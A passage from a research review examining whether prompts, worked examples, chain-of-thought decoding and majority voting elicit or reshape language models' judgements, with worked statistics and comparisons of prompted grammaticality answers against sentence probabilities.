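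LLaMA-30B, by contrast, answered "no" almost exactly as often as it should have in the last column, but its accuracy was only 4.9%. A model would give these answers if it applied the rule in the examples, "same sport, so yes", and ignored the prefix "im-". When the examples asked about implausible sentences, where the same sport means no, LLaMA-30B scored 99.0%. It evidently took the mapping from sports to answers from whichever examples it saw. This is better evidence of an induced rule than a constant "no" would be, because the answers depend on the content of each item.

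These models are old, and of the 14, only GPT-4 scored above chance on the sports task when the negative word was new. Ye and colleagues also tested how models use a chain of reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they use one they write themselves.

### Reasoning without examples or instructions

Kojima and colleagues obtained most of the gain on arithmetic without any examples, by adding "Let's think step by step". That is strong evidence that the examples are not the source of the ability, but the instruction is still a prompt. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the instruction too. They gave the model only the question and changed how the program picks tokens:

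1. Find the ten most probable first tokens of the answer, instead of only the most probable one.
2. Continue from each of them by greedy decoding, which gives ten different outputs.
3. Measure how confident the model was when it wrote the final answer in each output.
4. Keep the output with the highest confidence.

The confidence of output k is the average gap between the most probable token and the runner-up, taken over the tokens of the final answer:

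Δₖ = (1/n) Σₜ [p(x¹ₜ) − p(x²ₜ)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and x¹ₜ and x²ₜ are the two most probable tokens at position t, given everything before it. No step of the procedure uses the correct answer.

One example question is how many apples two people have in total if one has three and the other has two more than that. The most probable first token is "5", and the output that starts with it gives the wrong answer, 5 apples. An output that starts with "You" first states that the second person has five apples, then gives the correct total of eight.

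Google's PaLM-2 Large scored 34.8% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 63.2% with this procedure. Zero-shot CoT still did better, at 75.1%. The procedure also raised accuracy from 57% to 95% on questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. For Nicolas Cage, greedy decoding produced "odd", while two of the alternative outputs gave his birth year, 1964, and then the correct answer, "even".

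These chains can't have come from a prompt, because the input never changed, but they were not what the model would normally have said. Wang and Zhou solved 37% of the first 100 GSM8K problems by picking the model's most probable output, compared with 44% by greedy decoding and 72% by picking the most confident output. The method elicited an ability to reason, which is different from a latent judgement about a particular item. On the birth-year questions, greedy answers were not much better than guesses, so the model may not have formed a judgement until it wrote down the year. That fits the explanation that chains help by giving the model more computation.

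The procedure helped less on tasks that need more steps. In one task, the model must track a coin that several people may or may not flip. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou think that few-shot prompts play more of a "teaching" role in such tasks, because the examples show the model how to record the state after every step.

On the sports task, their procedure brought no gain (58.8% with greedy decoding and 58.0% without it). The outputs suggest why. One item asks whether it is plausible that Walker Buehler, a baseball player, "earned a trip to the penalty box". In one output, the model accepted the sentence if he was playing hockey. In another, it rejected the sentence in the context of a baseball game, and a third output began, "I'm not sure what you mean by 'plausible'". When given worked examples, the model wrote that Buehler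 plays baseball, that the penalty box is part of ice hockey, and that the answer is therefore no.

Without examples, the model already had the facts about both sports but lacked the answer key's definition of "plausible". CoT prompts need to supply that definition to achieve their high scores on this task. Wang and Zhou describe the few-shot prompt as constraining the model to follow an artificial strategy. The conditional yes about hockey is a reasonable answer, though it would be wrong according to the key.

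### Do recent models still need worked examples?

Many instruction-tuned models don't need worked examples for mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot CoT on all of GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral, with up to 72 billion parameters. All the prompts included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

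Once Cheng and colleagues had corrected the scoring on GSM8K, zero-shot prompts did as well as few-shot prompts or better for most of the stronger models. This held for several methods of choosing the examples, and the few exceptions were mostly as small as 0.2 points. Few-shot prompts had scored higher before the correction, but much of that advantage came from the scoring program, which took the last number in the output as the answer and often missed the boxed answer. The examples led the models to write their answers in a form the program could read.

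Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still gained from worked examples after the correction. So the earlier findings about few-shot CoT may have been right for the models of their time. Examples written by Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generally outperformed the traditional ones, but only occasionally worked better than giving no examples.

Cheng and colleagues also added noise to the examples for three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most cases, accuracy hardly fell. The 72-billion-parameter model did as well or slightly better with half of the tokens replaced. By contrast, irrelevant reasoning had eliminated the benefit of CoT for text-davinci-002 in 2022. The newer models did not need the examples because they had an explicit instruction to reason and had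 probably seen a lot of worked reasoning in training.

Cheng and colleagues infer from this test and from maps of the model's attention that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts are evidence against this. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, which together are about one in seven of all the problems. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the model used greedy decoding, though any other change to the prompt might have had a similar effect. On a judgement task, a researcher wants to explain such changes in individual answers.

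The study covers only mathematics and doesn't test models trained to reason at length by default. It uses DeepSeek-R1, one such model, only to write examples. These models produce long chains of reasoning without being asked, so worked examples are even less useful for showing them that style. On problems with a definite answer, the examples probably add little beyond the answer format.

This conclusion may not hold for judgement tasks, where the examples can also define what counts as a yes. If a model reasons well about the bakery question without examples but answers no, then switches to yes when given two examples, a lack of reasoning can't explain its first answer. The switch is more likely due to the labels in the examples and the standard of inference that their reasoning implies. So when worked examples change a reasoning model's judgement, that is better evidence that they taught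 it a new rule than the same change was in the models of 2022, which often needed examples to reason at all.

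## What does voting over sampled answers add?

Voting picks the answer that a model reaches most often under a particular prompt. This removes the randomness of a single sample but doesn't change how strongly the prompt inclines the model towards yes or no. Voting can therefore turn a slight leaning towards yes into a yes on nearly every item, whatever caused the leaning.

### Adding up the chains

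A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer through many different chains. The probability of an answer a to a question x is the sum over all the chains r that end in it:

P(a | x, prompt) = Σ_r P(r, a | x, prompt)

Nobody can list all the chains, but the share of samples that end in *a* estimates this sum. Wang and colleagues likewise describe voting as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths.

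Greedy decoding follows only one chain, which may be atypical. Suppose this chain has a probability of 0.1 and ends in "no", while 30 others have a probability of 0.03 each and end in "yes". The greedy answer is "no", but 90% of sampled chains would end in "yes", so a large vote corrects the answer to "yes". If the model answers in one word without reasoning, the greedy answer is already the most probable one, and a large vote will almost always agree with it.

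The most frequent answer also depends on the sampling settings. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that changing the diversity of the samples, for example by adjusting the temperature, changes both the accuracy that voting converges to and how quickly it converges. A model can therefore have different majority answers under different combinations of prompt and sampling settings.

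### How a vote magnifies a leaning

If one sample says yes with probability p, the probability that most of k independent samples say yes (for odd k) is

P_k(yes) = Σ_j C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j samples are yes. With p = 0.8 and five samples, the probabilities of three, four and five yes answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 0.94.

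Suppose a prompt makes a model say yes with probability 0.8 on every item whose correct answer is yes, and with probability 0.6 on every item whose correct answer is no. The test has equal numbers of both. These figures are invented, and the rest of the table follows from the formula.

| Samples per item | H | FA | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 70% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
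| 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 81% | 63% | 1.10 | −1.02 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 95% | 55% | 3.0 | −2.8 |

The yes-rate climbs as the number of samples grows, but accuracy rises and then falls. Going from one sample to five adds more hits than false alarms. After that, the hit rate has almost no room to rise, while false alarms keep increasing. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives the same rise and fall in accuracy for tests that mix easy and hard questions.

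When p is below one half, voting makes a yes less likely. If the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.2, the yes-rate would fall from 30% to 19% with five samples and to 5% with 41, and accuracy would be the same as in the table. So voting has no general tendency to raise or lower the yes-rate.

The rise in d′ is misleading, because the model's probabilities are the same in every row. A single sampled answer contains random noise, which makes the two kinds of item harder to tell apart. Voting averages out this noise, and also makes c more extreme because both probabilities are on the same side of one half. A researcher who compares single zero-shot answers with a vote over few-shot CoT answers may therefore credit the demonstrations with an improvement that came from the vote. Using the same number of samples in both conditions avoids this.

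*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed for a reliable vote grows with the inverse square of the margin between the two most probable answers, so halving the margin requires about four times as many samples. On a yes/no question, a 95% chance that the vote returns the more probable answer requires seven samples if the model gives that answer 80% of the time, about 65 at 60%, and about 270 at 55%. The four-to-one vote on the bakery question is therefore weak evidence even about the model's own leaning, because a model equally likely to say yes or no would still produce at least four yes answers out of five 19% of the time.

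### When items differ in p

On a real test, p varies from item to item, and its average doesn't determine the result of the vote. In the table, every item whose correct answer is no has a p of 0.6, and voting raises the false-alarm rate to 90%. If half of those items had a p of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the average would still be 0.6, but voting over 41 samples would lower the false-alarm rate to about 50% and raise accuracy to 75%.

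With enough samples, the yes-rate approaches the share of items whose p is above one half. Yi Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that accuracy likewise approaches the share of items the model gets right more than half the time. An item at exactly one half counts as half an item. If a model gives the same answer every time an item is sampled, voting does not change its answers.

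Liu also shows that if each question is asked twice, the accuracy of a three-sample vote can differ from a single sample's by at most half the rate at which the two answers disagree. The same algebra applies to the yes-rate, so if the two answers disagree on 10% of items, a three-sample vote can change the yes-rate by at most five percentage points.

Liu tested three small open models on two yes/no tasks: judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained at most 0.17 points from a vote of five because it nearly always gave the same answer. At a low temperature, two of its sampled answers differed on only about 0.6% of items. On the duplicates task, Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from five votes at a temperature of 0.2 but 2.57 points at 2.0, where its single answers were less accurate. So some of the gain from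 voting comes from removing noise that sampling introduced.

Variation in p also explains why researchers describe repeated samples as correlated. The program draws them independently, but some items are hard for the model every time, so errors cluster on those items. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 independent votes and, by the same formula, 40 count as only 3.1. The paper concludes that telling different samples to use different reasoning strategies doesn't solve this problem in competition mathematics.

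### Results on judgement tasks

Wang and colleagues' results with PaLM show that voting can reverse a loss caused by reasoning. The table adds ANLI, a test of inference in three rounds, to the tasks mentioned earlier. The CoT column uses greedy decoding.

| Task | Ordinary few-shot | CoT | CoT with vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
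| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

On RTE and e-SNLI, the answer from greedy decoding apparently often differed from the model's most common answer across many sampled chains. This is some evidence that the methods reveal the model's own judgement, since the same prompt could produce the better answer even when greedy decoding missed it. But every sample came from a prompt with worked examples, so the results can't show whether the model could also reach that answer without them.

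Voting helped little when single chains were close to guessing. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, the small model UL2 scored 53.3% with one chain and 54.9% with a vote, while PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Voting adds little accuracy if a model's probability of being right is near one half on most questions, or well above one half on some and well below it on others.

Voting also helps with questions that mainly require knowledge. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, into those that involve symbolic reasoning and those that mainly require knowledge. They tested GPT-4o without demonstrations. On symbolic reasoning, it scored 75.45% when it answered directly, 90.38% with CoT and 91.94% with a vote over 20 sampled answers. On knowledge, the scores were 85.56%, 87.12%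 and 88.04%. CoT helped far more with reasoning than with knowledge, but voting added a similar amount to each (1.6 and 0.9 points).

The prompts contained no worked examples, so the model can't have improved on knowledge questions by learning a rule from them. Hoshino and colleagues found that the model generated different plausible justifications even for factual questions, and they conclude that voting stabilises the model's reasoning without changing how it reasons. Their knowledge category includes two subjects on morality, but they don't report separate scores for them.

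The best evidence on yes/no judgements by newer models comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), in which models judged whether a research report or a coding session met a written requirement. Voting improved the verdicts of the six models tested with it, especially for coding, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes couldn't correct mistakes that a model made consistently.

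The wording of the prompt often mattered too. When Peng and colleagues told the models to insist that each requirement be explicitly and completely met, balanced accuracy on coding (the average of H and 1 − FA) rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. An instruction like this changes the standard for answering yes, and every sample in a vote would then apply the new standard.

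### Does agreement show that the answer was already there?

Agreement among samples under one prompt doesn't show that the answer predates the prompt. Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in which the answer was always (A), and these pushed models towards (A). If such a prompt made a model choose (A) in 80% of its samples, a vote over five samples would choose it at least 94% of the time. The model would appear confident in an answer that came from the order of the options.

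Voting can even widen the gap between a good prompt and a bad one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their worked examples with random ones, the single-answer accuracy of LaMDA, an older Google model, on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. With a vote over 40 sampled answers, accuracy was 27.7% with the correct examples and 23.4% with the corrupted ones. Voting with the corrupted examples still beat a single answer with the correct ones, but the gap between the prompts grew from 2.2 to 4.3 points.

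Comparing prompts with and without demonstrations is more informative. PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with zero-shot CoT and 56.5% with eight worked examples. Voting raised these scores to 69.2% and 74.4%, shrinking the gap from 13.5 points to 5.2. For many problems, the correct answer must already have been the most frequent one without any examples, even where greedy decoding missed it. This adds to the evidence that, in arithmetic, worked examples mostly elicit an existing ability. A judgement task allows the same comparison. If most zero-shot chains accept the bakery inference, the model already favoured yes without the bicycle and lamp demonstrations, although its direct answer was no. If hardly any do, the demonstrations must have changed its answer.

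### Agreement and correctness

Wang and colleagues found that answers that more samples agreed on were more often correct on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. Later results mostly confirm the correlation but show that it is too weak to rely on. Hoshino and colleagues report correlations of 0.40 to 0.46. According to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), agreement tracks correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but it measures how strongly a model favours its answer, not the probability that the answer is right.

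The largest of these audits, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), uses 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for an assignment. Correlations between agreement among samples and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate.

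Because the participants wrote their own prompts, Ding could check whether errors recurred when the wording changed. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. An error that recurs across many different prompts is more likely to come from the model than from the wording of any one prompt, though some of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

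Stable agreement among sampled answers can still come from a response bias. Ding reordered the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. The model has this kind of bias before it is prompted, but the bias isn't a judgement about the question. Repeated sampling can't expose it unless the order of the options also changes.

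Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with a small share of the vote if the wrong ones are scattered. Voting loses this advantage when the wrong answers agree. Yes/no questions never have it, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer and the correct one needs more than half. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) therefore treats two-answer questions as the worst case.

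Asking a model how confident it is may be a better way to spot its errors than checking whether its samples agree, at least for simple facts. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

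### Keeping the individual answers

For a researcher, the share of yes answers is usually more useful than the result of the vote. Votes of 21 to 20 and 41 to 0 both produce a yes, but in the first case the model's answers are almost evenly split. A vote can also distort the effect of a prompt. With 41 samples, a prompt that raises the probability of each answer being yes from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the chance of a majority yes from about 26% to 74%. A prompt that raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 changes it by twice as much, but the chance of a majority yes rises only from almost zero to about 10%.

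The vote shares also allow a threshold other than a simple majority. In the constructed case with p = 0.8 and 0.6, a simple majority of 41 samples gave an accuracy of 55%. Requiring at least 29 yes answers would accept 95% of the items that deserve yes and only 11% of those that deserve no, for an accuracy of 92%. The majority rule therefore discarded most of the information in the samples that could separate the two kinds of item. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar case for panels of different models, where the best threshold depends on how bad false acceptances are compared with false rejections. Choosing a threshold requires some items with known answers, and a threshold chosen for one prompt may not suit another.

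A split can also have more than one cause. If the model accepts the bakery inference in 60% of the chains, it may be unsure whether bread was for sale elsewhere, or it may read "infer" loosely in some chains and strictly in others. The vote share alone can't distinguish these causes. Sorting the chains by the standard stated in each would help, though a written chain may not reflect what produced the answer.

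## Do prompted judgements match the model's sentence probabilities?

For most judgement tasks, researchers have to ask the model for a verdict, but they can test grammaticality without asking a question or showing an example, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. A model that has learned English grammar should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". If prompting brings out a judgement that these probabilities already contain, the model's answers should agree with them. They agree only loosely, even in models that do well on both measures.

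### Measuring a preference without a question

The two sentences above form a minimal pair. They differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In direct probability measurement, a program runs the model on each sentence separately and adds up the log probabilities of the tokens:

log P(s) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Δ = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

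The model gets the pair right if Δ is above zero. As an invented example, suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" a probability of 0.001, and that "studied" is equally probable after either. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, and Δ is ln 40, or about 3.7.

This method ranks sentences but sets no threshold for accepting one, so it gives neither a yes-rate nor a criterion. A model could rank every pair correctly and still answer yes to every sentence when asked whether it is grammatical.

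Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that asking a model about a sentence tests whether it can report a distinction as well as make it. In one of their examples, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but a real model may not.

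### How far the answers drift from the probabilities

Hu and Levy compared the two methods in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They used four tasks:

- Word prediction: give the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings".
- Word comparison: choose the likelier of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "the interview".
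- Sentence judgement: say whether a single sentence is a good sentence of English.
- Sentence comparison: choose the better sentence of a minimal pair.

Each task had three kinds of prompt. One put a simple question directly before the sentence. Another contained an instruction and described the model as a helpful writing assistant. The most complex kind put the question after the sentence, so more text separated the sentence from the answer. None of the prompts contained demonstrations.

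Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, with a few exceptions on the two word-level tasks. For each item, Hu and Levy also correlated the strength of each model's preference under direct measurement with its strength under prompting. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved away from next-word prediction and as the prompt became less direct.

Part of the gap in sentence judgement may come from the scoring. Direct measurement only required a model to rank the two sentences correctly. Prompting required it to favour Yes for the good sentence and No for the bad one, so a model with a strong bias towards Yes would score about 50% however well it ranked them. But this bias can't explain the whole gap. Direct measurement also did better in sentence comparison, where the answers were 1 and 2 and the order was balanced. A constant bias wouldn't affect the correlations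 either, because they use the difference in the log probability of Yes between the two sentences.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a grammatical distinction even if it answers a question about it incorrectly. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its prompted answers as its performance, linguists' terms for what speakers know and what they do. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. As Hu and Levy understand him, a model always computes the same probabilities for the same text, so its errors can't come from a lack of time or resources, as people's errors can.

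### The dispute over GPT-3's grammar

Dentella and colleagues found that early OpenAI models called most sentences grammatical and were right little more than half the time. The choice of method matters for this result. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) responded in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by comparing the probabilities of the same sentences in minimal pairs.

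Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that models scored at or near the maximum on most of the constructions, and that the size of the models' preference strongly predicted people's judgements. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The teacher the student saw is happy". People were near chance on those sentences too.

The lean towards yes does not fully explain the difference. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a model with sensitivity d′ picks the right sentence from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z. The models' yes/no answers imply a d′ between 0.45 and 0.64, which would give only 62% to 67% accuracy on pairs. So the probabilities apparently contained information about grammar that was missing from the answers. However, the formula probably underestimates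 the accuracy the models could reach on pairs, because two sentences that share most of their words also share most of the factors other than grammar that make a sentence improbable.

In *Applying different evaluation standards to humans vs. Large Language Models overestimates AI performance*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) replied that researchers should test models' grammatical knowledge with the methods they use for people, which means asking questions. This is how Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) summarise their position in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

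This complaint has some merit, because a person who judges a single sentence has to set a threshold, and a model that ranks two sentences doesn't. The yes/no answers show that these models were poor at giving the kind of judgement people give, but the probabilities show that they had still learned most of the distinctions. The probabilities are more relevant to the question of latent judgements, since no prompt had supplied a rule.

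### Newer models sometimes do better when asked

Prompted answers are no longer always less accurate than sentence probabilities. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods of getting a judgement, all without demonstrations. Three used sentence probability, with or without a correction for length. Four measured probability after putting the sentence into a template, such as one that begins "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." The other two asked the model questions. The table gives accuracy for four of the methods on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs. The Llama 3 models have 70 billion parameters and the Qwen2 models have 57 billion.

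| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 3 Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 79.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Probability in a template | 84.4% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Choice between A and B | 77.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Comparison of P(yes) | 73.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

For the method in the last row, the program prompts the model to say whether each sentence is acceptable, calculates P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)), and chooses the sentence with the higher value. A model that gave yes a probability of 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.90 for the bad one would be scored as correct, although it would say yes to both. This scoring removes any constant bias towards yes, and the method using it was the most accurate for five of the six models tested on English. On a Chinese test, however, probability in a template was the most accurate for all six.

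The two leading methods also had different strengths. Comparing P(yes) worked better for subject-verb agreement, and the template worked better for quantifiers such as "all". Qwen2 scored 89.5% on English with a vote among five yes/no comparisons and 90.2% when two of the five votes came from the template method. A majority vote of 20 crowd workers scored 88.6%. If both methods simply measured the same preference, they would make the same errors, and mixing them would not improve the score. Ide and colleagues conclude that the methods draw on different aspects of the model's grammatical knowledge.

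### Do the answers reflect the model's own probabilities?

A model's prompted answers and its sentence probabilities can both be accurate because both track English grammar, so accuracy doesn't show that the answers depend on the probabilities. Song and colleagues tested for this dependence in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model's answers and probabilities favoured one sentence of a pair over the other, then compared its answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models.

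If a model can report its own sentence probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's, even when the two models are nearly identical. Comparing similar models matters because any two models trained on similar text will share many preferences. Some of the models in the study were versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

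Song and colleagues used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. For the main analysis they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right can't show which model's probabilities an answer reflects. They averaged forced choices over both orders of the two sentences.

All the models scored above chance with both methods. Models with at least 70 billion parameters scored higher with prompting, and smaller ones scored higher when their sentence probabilities were measured directly. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair. Cohen's κ was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

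On average, a model's answers predicted its own sentence probabilities about as well as they predicted those of a copy with a different random start or another model in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. When Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, the match within a model was slightly weaker than expected.

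They found the same result in a simpler task, in which the model chose the better next word for a text. The result held even for random sequences of words, which have no correct next word that could make all the models agree.

The test has limited power for the closest copies, because their probabilities were so similar that a model with perfect access to its own would have predicted its copy's almost as well. Models from the same family differed more, but their prompted judgements also matched their own probabilities no better than each other's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

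The result means that a model's prompted judgement is weak evidence about that model's own sentence probabilities. A researcher who wants to know whether a GPT-style model assigns a sentence low probability learns about as much by prompting a closely related model. But the model may still have a latent judgement. Its probabilities separate most pairs without any prompt, and its prompted answers are also accurate, so those answers must draw on some knowledge of grammar. The model's activations might encode that knowledge in a form that sentence probabilities only partly reflect.

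These results also don't show what effect worked examples or reasoning would have on the answers. Hu and Levy used neither, and they say it remains to be seen whether examples would bring the answers closer to the probabilities. Song and colleagues gave the model no chance to reason either, because they measured its answer immediately after the question.

### Examples can change the probabilities too

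The probability of a sentence depends on the text before it, so a demonstration can affect direct measurement even when the model isn't asked a question. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) found that this effect can be very large. It tested sentences that begin like "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", where the next verb should be "interrupts" because its subject is "boy". The plural nouns on either side can lead a model to favour "interrupt". With no other text in the prompt, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, gave the wrong form the higher probability in 91.8% of such cases.

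Earlier work gave people 40 training trials and feedback after every answer, but gave models no examples or instructions. The results suggested that people handle these sentences more reliably than models. Lampinen put two correct sentences before each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest type fell to 19.2% with two sentences and to 15.8% with eight. With two, it made fewer errors than people in every condition.

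A weaker preference for plural verbs doesn't fully explain the improvement. In sentences with a plural outer noun and a singular noun before the verb, Chinchilla without a prompt chose the plural verb 91.4% of the time when the plural was correct and 40.8% when it was wrong, for a d′ of 1.6. With a prompt of eight sentences, the rates were 99.4% and 6.2%, for a d′ of about 4.1.

One could object that the prompt taught the model the task. Several of Lampinen's results count against this:

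- The prompts contained no sentence of the hardest type and shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test.
- When he added another level of nesting ("The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters"), the error rate on the hardest type rose to 38.7%. That was still lower than people's error rate with one level fewer.
- Eight sentences with no nesting at all also brought errors on the hardest type well below both chance and the human rate.
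- An opening line that presented what followed as Noam Chomsky's examples of difficult grammatical sentences reduced errors without any demonstration, though on the hardest type they stayed above chance.

Lampinen's explanation is that Chinchilla learned from internet text, which contains many grammatical errors, and that the prompt mainly signals that correct sentences will follow. This is close to task recognition. But the structures in the examples probably also had some effect of their own, because errors on the hardest type fell gradually as he replaced plain sentences with nested ones, and rose when the prompt had an uneven mix of singular and plural nouns.

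His reanalysis of the human data also weakens the objection. When the 55 participants first saw an error of the hardest type after training, they gave the wrong response 53.7% of the time, no better than guessing. They may have improved with repetition, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Nobody knows how untrained people would do, because the training block included no errors of this type. The comparison with the model is also rough, since the people read Italian and looked for mistakes, while the model chose between English verbs.

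If people also need practice before they succeed, a model's failure without examples is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. But practice could teach both people and models something new. The stronger argument that the examples elicit an existing ability is that two unlabelled sentences with simpler nesting were enough, and these can hardly convey how agreement works in harder sentences.

The case is less clear when the examples closely match the test. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) asked GPT-4 whether centre-embedded sentences were grammatical. Half of them were missing a verb, as in "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". Accuracy was at or below chance with zero or five examples, but well above chance with ten. The examples had the same depth of embedding as the test sentence. GPT-4 might have recognised the construction or learned to check whether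 the sentence had as many verbs as nouns.

### Teaching the rule openly

Grammar prompting shows how much a model's answers change when the prompt states the rule. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write an explanation of about 250 words for each grammatical rule. They put the relevant explanation before a minimal pair and asked the same model or another one which sentence was more acceptable. They used pairs partly because models tended to answer yes in early tests with single sentences.

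The table gives average accuracy on 20 difficult kinds of English sentence pair from BLiMP. OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations. For the last column, the prompt contained three labelled pairs and no explanation.

| Model | Question only | CoT | Rule | Rule and CoT | Three labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.2% | 72.0% | 67.3% | 86.5% | 73.6% |
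| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 97.3% |

The rule raised accuracy by about 12 points in the two stronger models and by 5 or 6 in the weaker ones. Its content mattered, since GPT-4o scored only 75.8% when given an explanation of an irrelevant construction. It scored 77.8% when the prompt explained all the rules at once, so it seems to have had trouble finding the relevant one.

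Three labelled pairs helped the stronger models more than the stated rule did, so a few examples can change a model's judgements as much as deliberate teaching does. Scheinberg and colleagues report that grammar prompting beat the three examples by about 12 to 13 points in smaller models, but their English and Chinese figures for this comparison match the results for the rule combined with CoT. Haiku did worse with the rule alone than with three examples.

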